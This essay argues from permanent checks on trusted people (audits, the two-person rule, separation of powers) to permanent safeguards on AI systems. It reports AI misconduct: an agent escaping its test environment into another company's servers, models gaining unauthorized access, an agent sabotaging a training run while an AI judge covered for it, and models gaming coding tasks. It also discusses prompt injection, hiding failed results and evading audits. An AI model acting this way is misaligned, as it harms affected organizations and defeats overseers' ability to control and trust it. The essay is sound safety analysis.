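# Permanent checks on trusted people and the case for permanent AI safeguards

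## The argument from human checks to AI safeguards

Organizations that handle money, weapons or passengers keep checks on people they have good reason to trust, most of whom have done nothing wrong. A check is a procedure that lets someone else prevent, detect or reverse what a person or institution does, such as an audit, a second signature or a court review that can strike down a law.

Companies that build and use artificial intelligence now have to decide how much of this practice to copy. AI systems that once only answered questions have begun to write and run code, change configurations and submit jobs on shared computers. Developers try to keep these systems safe in two ways. They try to train a system to have good dispositions, meaning what a person or system tends to do when free to choose. Researchers call this work alignment. Developers also add safeguards, which are checks and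 limits outside the system, such as monitoring, restricted access or required approval. Safeguards take time and money, so it matters whether they are needed permanently or only until the dispositions prove good. One argument for making them permanent starts from the checks people already place on each other.

### Four checks on people

An audit is a review of the books by someone who did not keep them. It happens after the event, so it detects fraud and error rather than preventing them, though the prospect of an audit may deter some people. Banks pair audits with separation of duties, which divides a task so that nobody can both commit and conceal a wrong alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects fifty old control mechanisms with AI in mind and describes the banking version, in which whoever enters a payment cannot approve it and whoever approves it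 cannot hold the money.

The two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in a sensitive act. In the nuclear case, two officers turn two keys at the same time, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule stops an act before it happens, which matters most when the act is irreversible.

Under separation of powers, different bodies make, execute and judge the laws, and each has some ability to block the others. James Madison defended the design in 1788 in *The Federalist No. 51*, one of the essays urging Americans to ratify their constitution. He wanted officials to have both the legal means and the personal motives to resist encroachment from other branches: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." In the passage at the top of the Bill of Rights Institute's *Federalist No. 51*, he describes voters as "the primary control on the government" and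 the checks between branches as an additional safeguard.

Aviation relies on defense in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that a single failure does not cause an accident. Regulators certify the aircraft, the crew works through a checklist, two pilots watch each other, and a flight recorder preserves the evidence if all of these fail, as they sometimes do. At Tenerife in 1977, a junior crew member had misgivings about the captain's decision but did not pursue them, and the collision that followed remains the worst accident in aviation. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that captains have since had to answer a co-pilot's doubts. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the regulator had let Boeing check much of the aircraft itself.

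### The argument and the objection

The argument from these practices to AI runs as follows.

1. People who have earned trust remain under checks.
2. The reasons for checking them do not lapse once they have earned it.
3. The same reasons apply to AI systems.
4. So safeguards on AI systems should stay in place indefinitely, however trustworthy the systems prove.

The opening premise is well documented, and some of the evidence comes from technology companies. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* explains that firms such as Facebook guard against their own engineers by requiring several people to approve a sensitive command and having someone review new code before it can access private data.

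The next premise needs reasons for checks that apply even to people of good character, such as honest mistakes and deception by outsiders. Madison's argument is less useful here because it rests on doubts about human nature. He granted that if angels governed, no controls on government would be necessary, so someone who believed that engineers had built an AI as good as an angel could accept his argument and still stop monitoring the AI. The bankers' rule supports the premise better, since on Rosenbacke and colleagues' account it exists "because nobody sees their own mistake."

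Most of the dispute is about whether these reasons also apply to AI. One reason to think they do is that a system with faultless motives can still do harm. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) illustrates this with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system will read. A perfectly aligned agent that always tries to help will follow the planted instructions if it cannot tell them from legitimate ones, so improving its motives would not solve the problem.

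In July 2026, an AI agent under evaluation at OpenAI escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the agent kept pursuing its assigned objective after containment failed, and that alignment therefore cannot replace control over the conditions in which an agent acts. That may be right, but a well-disposed agent would presumably have recognized that another company's servers were out of bounds, and for the test OpenAI had made the model less likely to refuse hacking requests. The incident could therefore be evidence of a problem with the agent's disposition as easily as with its containment.

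DeBardeleben also gives a reason to doubt that human checks will work as well on AI systems. A person deciding whether to misuse authority knows they could lose their job, reputation or freedom. An AI system has no career to protect, and the people and firms around it bear the consequences. He calls this accountability asymmetry and concludes that AI systems require greater reliance on outside controls. The same procedure may therefore achieve less with an AI system. An audit that deters a banker from misconduct, for example, might only detect it in an AI agent. Commenters on *Comparing risk* add that human colleagues have separate interests, and that a company can fire one bad developer out of a hundred and lose about 1 percent of the team. If a hundred AI agents run on one underlying model, any remedy for one of them affects all hundred. Rosenbacke and colleagues present their fifty mechanisms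 as illustrations, not as evidence that arrangements from other fields will work on AI. The reasons for checking people might therefore apply to AI systems even if particular mechanisms don't work on them.

A more basic objection is that the checks would not work, even if every reason for having them is sound. On this view, checks on people succeed because the people being checked are not far more capable than their checkers. The capability gap is how far the one being checked exceeds the checker in the skills that matter for the check, and it may be much wider between AI systems and people than between any two people. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses central banks as an example of a tolerable gap. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but with the help of staff economists they can tell whether the bank is meeting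 its inflation target, and they can replace its leaders. Rost doubts that any human body could oversee an AI system this well if it could not follow the system's reasoning.

### Whether a check should stay and whether it can carry the load

The argument from human checks and the objection to it can both be right, because they concern different questions. Whether a check should stay depends on whether it reduces risk enough to justify the burden it imposes. Whether it is strong enough to rely on depends on whether it would keep risk acceptable if the person or AI being checked had a worse disposition than anyone thought. The argument, if sound, establishes that AI safeguards should stay, but not how strong they are. The capability gap first threatens their strength. It gives a reason to remove them only if they become so weak that they no longer justify their burden, or so reassuring that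 people stop looking for problems.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on AI in government agencies, gives an example of oversight that remains while its burden changes. If a system is reliably aligned to a statute's objectives, reviewers can spend less effort checking whether it is trying to do the right thing and more checking whether it succeeds. Accountability is still needed because the system may have the wrong objectives or fail to achieve the right ones.

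A simple formula keeps the questions apart:

**risk = chance of a harmful attempt or error × chance that the check misses it**

Analysts of nuclear security use a longer version that also multiplies by the consequences. Disposition mainly determines the chance of an attempt, skill determines much of the chance of an error, and the check determines the chance of a miss. In slides for INCOSE, a professional body of systems engineers, Gregory Wyss makes nearly the same division with two questions from an attacker's point of view, "Would I do it if I could?" and "Could I do it if I wanted to?" He also warns that the likelihood of an attack is hard to predict, since it depends on the attacker's motives and on what other targets are available. That warning applies with some force to AI systems, because nobody can interview them about their motives, if they have any, and be sure of the answer.

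The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the formula behaves. Read each as a chance per sensitive task.

| Situation | Attempt or error | Check misses | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good disposition, good check | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Bad disposition, good check | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| Good disposition, weak check | 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10,000 |
| Good disposition, no check | 1 in 1,000 | always | 1 in 1,000 |
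| Bad disposition, weak check | 1 in 2 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 20 |

Suppose the accepted level of risk is 1 in 5,000, and a good disposition combined with a good check brings the risk to half that. Without the check, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000, five times the accepted level. If the check stays but the disposition goes bad, the risk is 1 in 20, or 250 times the accepted level. A safeguard or disposition is load-bearing if its removal would raise the risk above the accepted level, so both are load-bearing here. If the accepted level were 1 in 500 instead, the good disposition would be enough alone, and the check would be useful but not load-bearing.

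The weak check still removes a tenth of the risk, so it might be worth keeping permanently if it takes few resources to run. But if the disposition fails, nearly half of all tasks end in harm even with the check in place. The table therefore supports both the defense that the check helps and the objection that it would not keep people safe if the disposition failed.

The volume of work matters too. A 1 in 10,000 risk of harm per task may be tolerable for an employee who handles a few sensitive tasks a week, but at the same rate a fleet of AI agents handling 100,000 a day would cause about ten harms a day.

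The formula is always valid if the miss rate is the rate for the attempts and errors that actually occur. For simplicity, the table changes one number and holds the other fixed, but in practice they change together. A visible check reduces attempts by people who fear getting caught, though DeBardeleben's asymmetry would weaken this effect for AI. But someone who means harm looks for weaknesses in the check, so one that catches nine in ten accidents may catch far fewer deliberate acts. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this of advanced AI, which may be able to understand a check and plan around it. The 1 in 20 in the second row is therefore probably optimistic.

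Large societies rely on several systems to make trust possible. In *AI and Trust*, the security writer Schneier (2025) lists these as morals, concern for reputation, laws and security technologies, and he observes that laws and technologies scale better and so allow bigger and more complex societies. Anthropic also combines several safeguards in its constitution for its Claude models. It relies mainly on Claude's character and judgment, with a short list of absolute prohibitions as a backstop, but it also tells Claude that it is "not the only safeguard against misuse" and need not act as the last line of defense. It is less clear how long this arrangement should last. In its summary of the document, Anthropic asks current models not to undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development", which is well short of a commitment to permanent safeguards.

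### Adding a second check

If one check misses too much, the natural remedy is to add another. How much the second check helps depends on whether the two are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the other's chance of missing. If two independent checks each miss 1 problem in 10, both will miss 1 in 100. For the good disposition in the table, adding the second check lowers the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

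Now suppose that half of each check's misses have a shared cause. This is a common-cause failure: one cause defeats several layers at once. Each check still misses 1 in 10 overall. In 1 case in 20 the shared cause strikes and both miss together. In the other 19 cases out of 20 the checks work separately, and each must miss 1 in 19 of those to keep its overall rate at 1 in 10. The chance that both miss is then

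1/20 + (19/20 × 1/19 × 1/19) = 1/19.

Adding the second check makes the pair not quite twice as good as a single check, rather than ten times better as intended. Almost all of the remaining failures come from the shared cause. A third check with the same weakness would barely help, since the joint miss rate cannot fall below 1 in 20 no matter how many such checks are added.

Shared causes of failure can be hard to see on an organization chart. Enron's outside auditor looked like a separate layer, but Enron paid it millions, and it approved Enron's accounts. For software that could kill astronauts, NASA tries to prevent shared failures by giving the checking team its own technical staff, managers and budget, a practice Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe. Layers can also fail through collusion, in which parties who are meant to check one another secretly cooperate, but a common cause can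 defeat them without any such agreement.

With AI, the most obvious possible shared cause of failure is the model itself. DeBardeleben recounts a simulated experiment by Anthropic in which an AI research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. The experiment shows that such a failure can happen but does not measure how often it happens in real deployments. Using models from different developers should help somewhat. However, DeBardeleben cautions that models trained on similar text by similar methods will share many failures, and that a common software interface can compromise supposedly separate components at once. He thinks the strongest separation comes from independently built reviewers that also have different information and authority.

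Rost's objection is about common causes of failure. An opaque central bank can still have to answer to a legislature, which can still replace its leaders, so a weakness in one check doesn't disable the others. But all of these checks depend on an overseer who can judge how well the bank is doing. Rost argues that if a system became so capable that no overseer could judge it, the checks would weaken together. In the example, the share of misses with a common cause would rise from half toward all. If all misses had a common cause, two checks together would miss 1 in 10, the same as one check, even before accounting for how the gap between the system and its overseer makes each check worse.

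## Why trusted people remain under checks

If the only reason to check someone is doubt about their character, each year of good conduct weakens the case, and the checks could eventually stop. Justifying permanent checks therefore takes reasons that a good record does not remove, and there are at least seven. Selection sometimes picks the wrong people, people change after selection, and honest people make errors. Criminals can coerce or impersonate trusted people. Successors inherit their offices, outsiders need assurance, and checks deter misconduct. The evidence is much better for some of these reasons than for others, and deterrence, which many people would name first, is among the hardest to document.

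### Designing for a knave

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed a maxim of political writers that anyone designing a constitution should assume every man is "a knave" who cares only for his own interest. Hume did not believe this was true of people in general, and he admitted it was strange for a maxim to be "true in politics" and "false in fact".

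His explanation was that people are generally more honest in private life, where concern for their honor restrains them, than in public office. Inside a party the restraint weakens, since a man who advances the party's interest can count on his colleagues' approval and soon learns to ignore everyone else. Majority voting makes this worse, because a government can go wrong even when many decent people serve in it. If self-interest sways 51 of 100 senators, the senate acts as though the other 49 had no public spirit.

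Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from Hume, and Madison argued in *The Federalist No. 51* that each branch of government must be independent. Its members should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other branches, and should not depend on them for pay. Personal motives can then support legal checks. A senator who enjoys his influence has a reason to resist a president who tries to take over the Senate's powers, and the constitution gives him a vote to do so. By protecting his position he also protects the public, even if he is not especially virtuous.

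Madison wanted the strength of each defense to match the danger. The legislature naturally dominates a republic, so his remedy was to divide it into two houses elected in different ways. The executive was weaker and needed reinforcement, but he doubted that an absolute veto would provide it, because a president might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. Madison generally wanted each branch to have little say in appointing the members of the others, but he made an exception for judges. They need special qualifications, so it may be best for another branch to choose them, and a judge with permanent tenure soon stops feeling dependent on whoever made the appointment.

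### Selection errs and people change

Hume's point is about parties, so the better evidence on trusted individuals, such as a bookkeeper who works alone, comes from records of insiders (people who misuse access that their organization gave them). The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has collected such cases from its members for thirty years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the newest edition of its Report to the Nations, covers 2,402 frauds by employees, managers and owners in 143 countries and territories.

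In 64 percent of the cases, the victim organization had run a background check before hiring the person who later defrauded it. Of those checks, 88 percent found nothing. The other 12 percent found at least one warning sign, and the organization hired the person anyway. ASIS (2026), an association of security professionals, notes the report's finding that only 4 percent of cases involved someone with an earlier fraud conviction. Even a perfect search of conviction records would have flagged very few of these people.

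The ACFE figures show that some dishonest people pass background checks, and that an employer can't tell from a clean result which ones they are. The figures don't show that the checks are useless, because everyone in the sample got the job. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants would steal, and a check turns away 15 of them while the other five are hired. A survey of frauds would then find that every thief had passed the check, although it had stopped three-quarters of the applicants who would have stolen.

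The figures on rank are harder to explain away.

| Position of the person committing fraud | Median loss | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months |

Losses rise with length of service too, from a median of $50,000 for people in their first year to $200,000 for those with more than ten years. Executives and veterans can cause larger losses without being less honest than new clerks, because they control more money and know the procedures better, and some can order a subordinate to ignore a control. The organization gave them these advantages because it trusted them. A good record lowers the chance that someone will attempt fraud, but the promotions that follow increase the damage an attempt would do. Going by the median losses for the two positions, an executive would have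 to be less than one-ninth as likely as a junior employee to commit fraud for their expected losses to be equal.

Some trusted people who later steal were probably honest when they were hired. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) studied failures at nuclear sites, banks, armies and bodyguard units. They report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. One of these insiders, Leonid Smirnov, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992 from a Russian facility where he had worked for many years.

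Events can also change a person's loyalties. In June 1984 the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi sent forces against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Officials then suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, because she could not claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. In October two of the guards killed her. One of them had served for many years and was her favorite. If the events of that year gave him his motive, no check when he was hired could have found it.

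Repeated screening helps with this but can miss people. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Bunn and Sagan chose their cases for the lessons in them, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often trusted staff turn against their employers. They call serious insider problems relatively rare, but still conclude that a manager who believes every employee is trustworthy needs measures against insider theft. This seems right for nuclear material even if theft is very rare, since a single theft may be intolerable. A shop that loses a little stock each year could reasonably decide otherwise.

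### Mistakes, coercion and impersonation

Even people with good motives need checks, because they can make mistakes or miss problems. The captain at Tenerife did not intend a collision. In a recent case described by Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorized network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reviewed roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations.

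The US Air Force's version of the two-person rule, the two-person concept, forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain critical components. Each of the two people must know the task well enough to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step. The rule adds to screening, since the Air Force has already screened both people for reliability and continues to monitor them. It works the same way against mistakes and betrayal, because the second person can see that a step is wrong without knowing the reason for it.

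Coercion is a separate problem because it turns a person's good qualities against the organization. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Two managers had to cooperate to open the vault, so the thieves disguised themselves as police officers, went to both managers' homes and took their families hostage. (Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.) Bunn and Sagan point out that no screening program can stop people from acting to protect their families.

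The robbery is a reason to check even loyal people, but it also defeated a two-person rule. The rule forced the thieves to seize two households where one would otherwise have been enough, but they could reach both people by the same method. A third approver in another city, whose name the thieves did not know, would have been harder to reach. Permanent checks also make trusted staff less useful to attackers, who gain most from controlling whoever has the fewest limits on their access. If an organization lifted the checks on its most trusted staff, they would become the best people to kidnap or impersonate.

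### Successors, outsiders and deterrence

An office usually outlasts the person who holds it. Hume saw the problem this creates for the British crown, whose power always rests with one king or minister. These people differ in ambition, ability, courage and popularity, so a power that is too great for one may be too small for another, and Hume saw no way to fix an amount that would suit them all. Relaxing a check because the current office-holder is good creates the same problem, since the next one will inherit the relaxed arrangement and may have an interest in keeping it.

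Outsiders need checks because they cannot see what insiders know. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which in 1987 agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Each government knew what was on its own sites, but the other had no reason to accept an assurance it could not verify. Similarly, an honest treasurer knows that no money is missing but needs an audit to prove it to the members.

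Deterrence assumes that people who expect to be caught are less likely to attempt wrongdoing. US bank supervisors have long advised banks to keep staff in sensitive positions away from their work for two consecutive weeks each year. Concealing a fraud often takes daily attention, such as altering a statement before a customer sees it, and a temporary replacement may notice what the absent employee was hiding. An employee who knows the leave is coming may decide not to commit fraud in the first place.

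ACFE found a median loss of $65,000 at organizations with job rotation or mandatory vacations and $128,000 at those without. The frauds lasted 8 months with these controls and 12 months without them. The difference in losses was similar for surprise audits, and frauds lasted 8 months at organizations that had them and 16 months at those that didn't. The controls may not have caused these differences, because organizations that adopt them differ in other ways. Only 8 percent of victim organizations with fewer than 100 employees had job rotation or mandatory vacations, against 32 percent of larger ones. The data are consistent with the view that checks catch fraud sooner, but they provide little evidence of how much fraud checks deter, because they include only frauds that happened.

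Formal checks also catch less fraud than their prominence suggests. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, and internal audits came second with 15 percent. More than half of the tips came from employees, many of whom presumably had no duty to check anything and noticed something wrong.

### Which reasons carry over to AI systems

The table pairs each reason with its closest counterpart in an AI system. Most of the reasons also apply to AI, but the details differ in ways that affect how a check should work.

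| Reason to check trusted people | Counterpart in an AI system | Does the reason carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection errs | Training produces a bad disposition and testing misses it | Yes, but developers can test a model far more thoroughly than employers can test applicants |
| People change | New tools, instructions or users change what the system does | Yes |
| Honest people make mistakes | The system takes a harmful shortcut that looks reasonable | Yes |
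| Criminals coerce or impersonate them | Attackers manipulate what the system reads | Yes, and the attack costs less |
| Offices pass to successors | A retrained model takes over the old one's access | Yes, and it happens more often |
| Outsiders need assurance | Users and governments cannot see how the system was built or tested | Yes |
| Checks deter | The system expects a penalty | Doubtful |

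AI systems compare most favorably with people in how they can be tested. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, describes a cycle that no employer could run on a member of staff. Developers train a model and then audit it by several methods at once, including tools that examine its internal workings. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training to an earlier point and change something. They repeat this until the audits find nothing, and keep monitoring the model after release. In one early case, Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and found signs that the model was gaming its coding tasks. Changes to the training partly fixed the problem.

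Bowman argues that a model of roughly human ability would find it very hard to evade half a dozen such methods, which together are more thorough than anything human spies have faced. The model would have to plan harm without leaving any trace in its internal activity or written reasoning, and tell real opportunities apart from many artificial ones.

But he also warns that each time developers retrain a model to get past an audit, they may produce one that has learned to pass without becoming any safer. How much this matters depends partly on how often training goes wrong. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a model with a bad disposition, and the audits catch 19 in 20 bad models and never reject a good one. If developers retrain until a model passes, 1 in 21 of the models that pass will be bad. If nine attempts in ten go wrong, the same audits will pass a bad model nearly one time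 in three. A long run of failed attempts is therefore a reason to trust the eventual pass less. The calculation also assumes that the audits stay equally good, and repeated retraining undermines that assumption.

A passing result also goes out of date quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it and users find new uses for it. A retrained model is more like an employee's successor than the same employee a year later. It may inherit the access its predecessor earned but not the predecessor's dispositions. Developers can test the new model before it starts work, but they have to do so after each retraining.

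Honest mistakes are a reason to keep checks on trusted people, and the same reason applies to AI agents with little change. DeBardeleben imagines an agent rescuing a failed physics simulation on a shared supercomputer. It could get the run to finish by loosening a tolerance or by dropping the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. Either change would complete the assigned task but hide evidence that the scientists need. He adds that an agent may widen its own authority through many small steps that each look reasonable, so a reviewer who sees only the latest step would approve it. This is a reason to audit months of activity as well as require approval for single actions.

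Prompt injection is the AI counterpart of coercion. The thieves in Northern Ireland had to hold two families hostage, but an attacker only needs to put text where an AI system will read it, and the same text may work on every copy. Requiring a second bank manager gave little protection once the thieves had coerced him too. Similarly, having a second AI system approve the first one's actions gives little protection if both read the same planted text.

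Deterrence is the reason least likely to apply to AI systems, because of the accountability asymmetry. DeBardeleben grants that future systems might care about staying in operation or keeping a good reputation, and that penalties could then influence them. But he doubts that this would be an improvement, because a system that wanted to keep running might also resist shutdown or hide its defects from developers.

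Penalizing a behavior in training may leave a model with a lasting tendency to avoid it, which could look much like deterrence from the outside. The model could also learn to avoid the behavior only where a penalty seems likely. Penalties clearly do reach the company that deploys a system, through lawsuits and lost customers. DeBardeleben thinks these penalties are useful, but says they have to lead to controls that work before the agent acts, or they amount to an explanation of who pays afterwards.

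Madison's scheme works less well for AI for the same reason. Engineers can easily give an AI reviewer the means to resist, such as the power to block an action. A motive is harder to supply, because the reviewer has no position of its own to defend. DeBardeleben's closest substitute is to give components different objectives, so that one works to finish the simulation while another checks whether the result is still scientifically valid. Madison would probably also have had doubts about who appoints the reviewer. If one company trains the reviewer and the system it reviews from the same base model, the two are about as separate as two branches of government chosen by the same person.

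Companies that replace staff with AI agents also stand to lose many of the people who supply tips. Ordinary employees were the largest source of tips in the ACFE data, and a workflow run by agents may have no bystanders to report what they see. Developers could train agents to report one another, but the agents might not do so reliably, or might collude to cover for each other.

### How long the safeguards would last

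Some people who defend safeguards on AI systems say explicitly that they are not arguing for permanent ones. Bowman's essay is about early artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with the abilities of a human expert in at least some important fields. He expects his two main assumptions to start failing once systems reason far better than people. Existing training methods may no longer be enough to align them, and the systems may get around the audits in ways no human tester would have thought of. He hopes that early systems will by then have done much of the research needed to replace the methods. He would also choose safeguards more selectively as evidence about a model's alignment comes in. The essay supports heavy checking for a period and leaves open what should follow.

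DeBardeleben ties the amount of control to what a system can change, how easily someone could undo the change, and how likely anyone is to notice a failure. He sets no end date for these controls. A program that only summarizes logs would need little supervision, while an agent that can alter simulation inputs and submit jobs would need a lot for as long as it had those powers. In this literature, his rule comes closest to the practice of banks, which apply the same checks to whoever does a given job. However, part of his argument depends on the fact that most systems deployed today have no lasting interests of their own, and this may change.

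He also gives an example of a safeguard that would be needed even if a model had a good disposition. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it reported low levels of misaligned behavior. It still limited the less restricted model, Mythos, to approved users, because malicious users could do serious damage with its hacking ability. This safeguard is a check on the users. Better alignment would remove the need for it only if the model could reliably identify legitimate requests, and a model often cannot verify who is asking.

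Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, uses the most absolute wording. It says that the company's models must never resist correction or shutdown. The rule has no expiry date, but it describes how the models should be disposed to behave. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree with the rule and point out that it doesn't specify who controls the shutdown switch or who decides to use it.

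The argument from human institutions supports a position close to DeBardeleben's. It gives a reason to keep checking AI systems even as the particular checks change, much as banks have kept audits through many changes in how they store records. None of the seven reasons settles the harder question of how much a society should depend on those checks if the systems become much more capable than their overseers.

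### Outside checks on AI companies

AI companies are themselves trusted parties. They decide what their systems may do, test those systems and announce the results, and outsiders mostly have to take their word. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts, with secure access to confidential information, would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices. The audits would cover the whole organization, including systems that only its staff use, because a model can cause harm without being released to the public.

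Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, graded by how little the auditors take on trust. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the proposal, the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now an audit can support a company's claims but cannot rule out such deception.

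In the ACFE cases, 83 percent of the victim organizations had their financial statements audited externally, yet external audits were the first to detect no more than 5 percent of the frauds. Financial auditors have aims besides finding fraud, so the comparison with AI audits is loose, but it suggests that an annual audit would find few of the problems an AI company failed to notice or preferred to hide. Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring between larger assessments, and they want an audit's conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

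A more intrusive arrangement puts the evaluators inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. "Permanent" here seems to mean standing access rather than a visit before each release, and it is not a promise about the distant future. An evaluator who is there every day could have asked about the strange network traffic in May instead of reading about it after July.

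In Madison's terms, access is only part of the means. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that, at most AI companies, an outsider can ask questions, give warnings or publish, but cannot stop anything. Evaluators' motive also needs protection, because those who work beside a company's staff and hope for its next contract may become reluctant to annoy it. Madison relied on permanent tenure to free judges from whoever appointed them. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and AI companies, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They also want a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

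Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October 2026, would add a supervisor with the authority to stop a system and a record of every important decision. The record would name the person who made the decision and state what challengers said beforehand. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the power to stop a system only a claim until someone has used or tested it. A company could begin publishing these decision records next week without anyone's agreement. It would need a contract to give an outsider the power to stop its system and a law to make that power last.

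## The view that checks require rough equality

When two officers must each turn a key, one can refuse and the other can do little about it. She is about as strong as he is, and if he threatened her, other people could arrest him afterwards. The rule depends on rough equality, the condition that no party is strong enough to dominate the others without their cooperation. People who design checks rarely mention this condition because individual people nearly always meet it, but an AI system might not. If checks on people work only because of rough equality, checks on AI systems could fail once the systems are far more powerful than the people checking them, even if all seven reasons for having the checks are sound.

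Philosophers wrote about the condition of rough equality long before AI systems existed. The claims in the three best-known passages differ, and none is broad enough to support the modern argument.

### Equality in Hobbes, Hume and Hart

Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that differences in strength and quickness between people don't amount to much, since "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining others in the same danger. He thought minds were even more equal than bodies, because practical wisdom comes from experience, and equal time gives people about equal experience of whatever they apply themselves to.

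Hobbes thought that equality makes people fight rather than keeping them in check. Two people of similar ability who want the same thing both hope to get it, so each has a reason to strike first, and without a common power over them the result is war. Equality supports checks only indirectly, because the danger gives everyone a reason to accept limits. While everyone remains free to do anything, nobody is safe, "how strong or wise soever he be", so even the strongest person gains by giving up some freedom if others do the same. An agent that no plot or alliance could threaten would lack this reason to accept limits. It might still keep its agreements for some other reason, a case Hobbes doesn't discuss. But he expected little from promises alone, since he thought they bind people only through fear of what follows if they break them.

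His grounds for equality apply poorly to AI. Thousands of copies of one system can work at the same time, and developers can train the next version on what those copies did, so equal time no longer gives equal experience. Plotting in secret is harder against a system that reads the plotters' email. An alliance of the weak is still possible, and for now it would have a large advantage, because people control the computers and the power stations.

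In *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume took up the case that Hobbes left out. He imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind ever to resist, whatever people did to them. People would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently but no duty of justice toward them, and the creatures could own nothing that a person wanted. Human "compassion and kindness" would be "the only check" on human will. But compassion is a disposition of the strong and doesn't let anyone else step in, as a check would, so Hume's creatures have no checks.

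The conclusion follows from Hume's theory that justice gets all its merit from being useful. Rules of property and restraint are useful between parties who can hurt each other, and he saw no use for them where one side can never cause the other any trouble. He thought them equally useless where everyone cares about their neighbors as much as about themselves. Someone who thinks justice has another source can reject the conclusion. Hume doesn't say that moderate inequality ends justice, or that the strong may be cruel.

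Of Hume's real examples, only animals fit the description. He wrote that their superiority tempted Europeans in the Americas to imagine that they stood in the same position toward the native peoples as toward animals, and that they abandoned humanity as well as justice. The strong can therefore misjudge how much stronger they are, and their compassion can fail when the weak have nothing else to rely on. Hume also wrote that men had enough force to keep women in subjection as long as the men stayed united, but he thought women could usually break up the alliance and win a share of the rights. He was much too optimistic, since English wives had little control over their own property for more than a century after he wrote. This still matters for AI, because a weaker party has a better chance against stronger ones when they are divided.

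The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart was more interested in enforcement. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he wrote that nobody is powerful enough to dominate other people for more than a short time without help, because "Even the strongest must sleep". This gives everyone a reason to accept mutual restraint. It also makes punishment workable, since the law's supporters can normally overpower lawbreakers. If some individuals were vastly stronger, the lawbreakers might win, and trying to punish them could be as dangerous as the crimes. The weak would have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their protection.

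Hart knew that this depended on a fact about human beings that could have been different, and he imagined people who were much stronger than the rest and needed less sleep. AI systems don't need sleep, but they do need electricity, which people can cut off as long as they control the supply.

Hart accepted that some law can survive without equality. States have always been very unequal, and for centuries nobody could organize sanctions against the strongest, but international law still governed matters that powerful states did not consider vital. If the same held for AI, people could keep the rules that a much stronger system didn't mind following but would lose the ones they most needed. Hart also thought that equality between individuals doesn't protect everyone, because a group whose members cooperate willingly can use the law to oppress the rest, as slave-owning societies did.

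The political philosopher John Rawls built a similar condition into his theory of justice. He assumed that people's abilities are close enough that "no one among them can dominate the rest". In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether this would be true of future AI systems capable enough to count as persons. They point out that a system of merely human ability could copy itself cheaply, last indefinitely and run in as many places as the available computing power allowed. Rough equality could therefore fail without any superhuman intelligence. They leave open whether it would. They think people would need new principles of justice for a society with such different members, and they don't conclude that justice would lapse.

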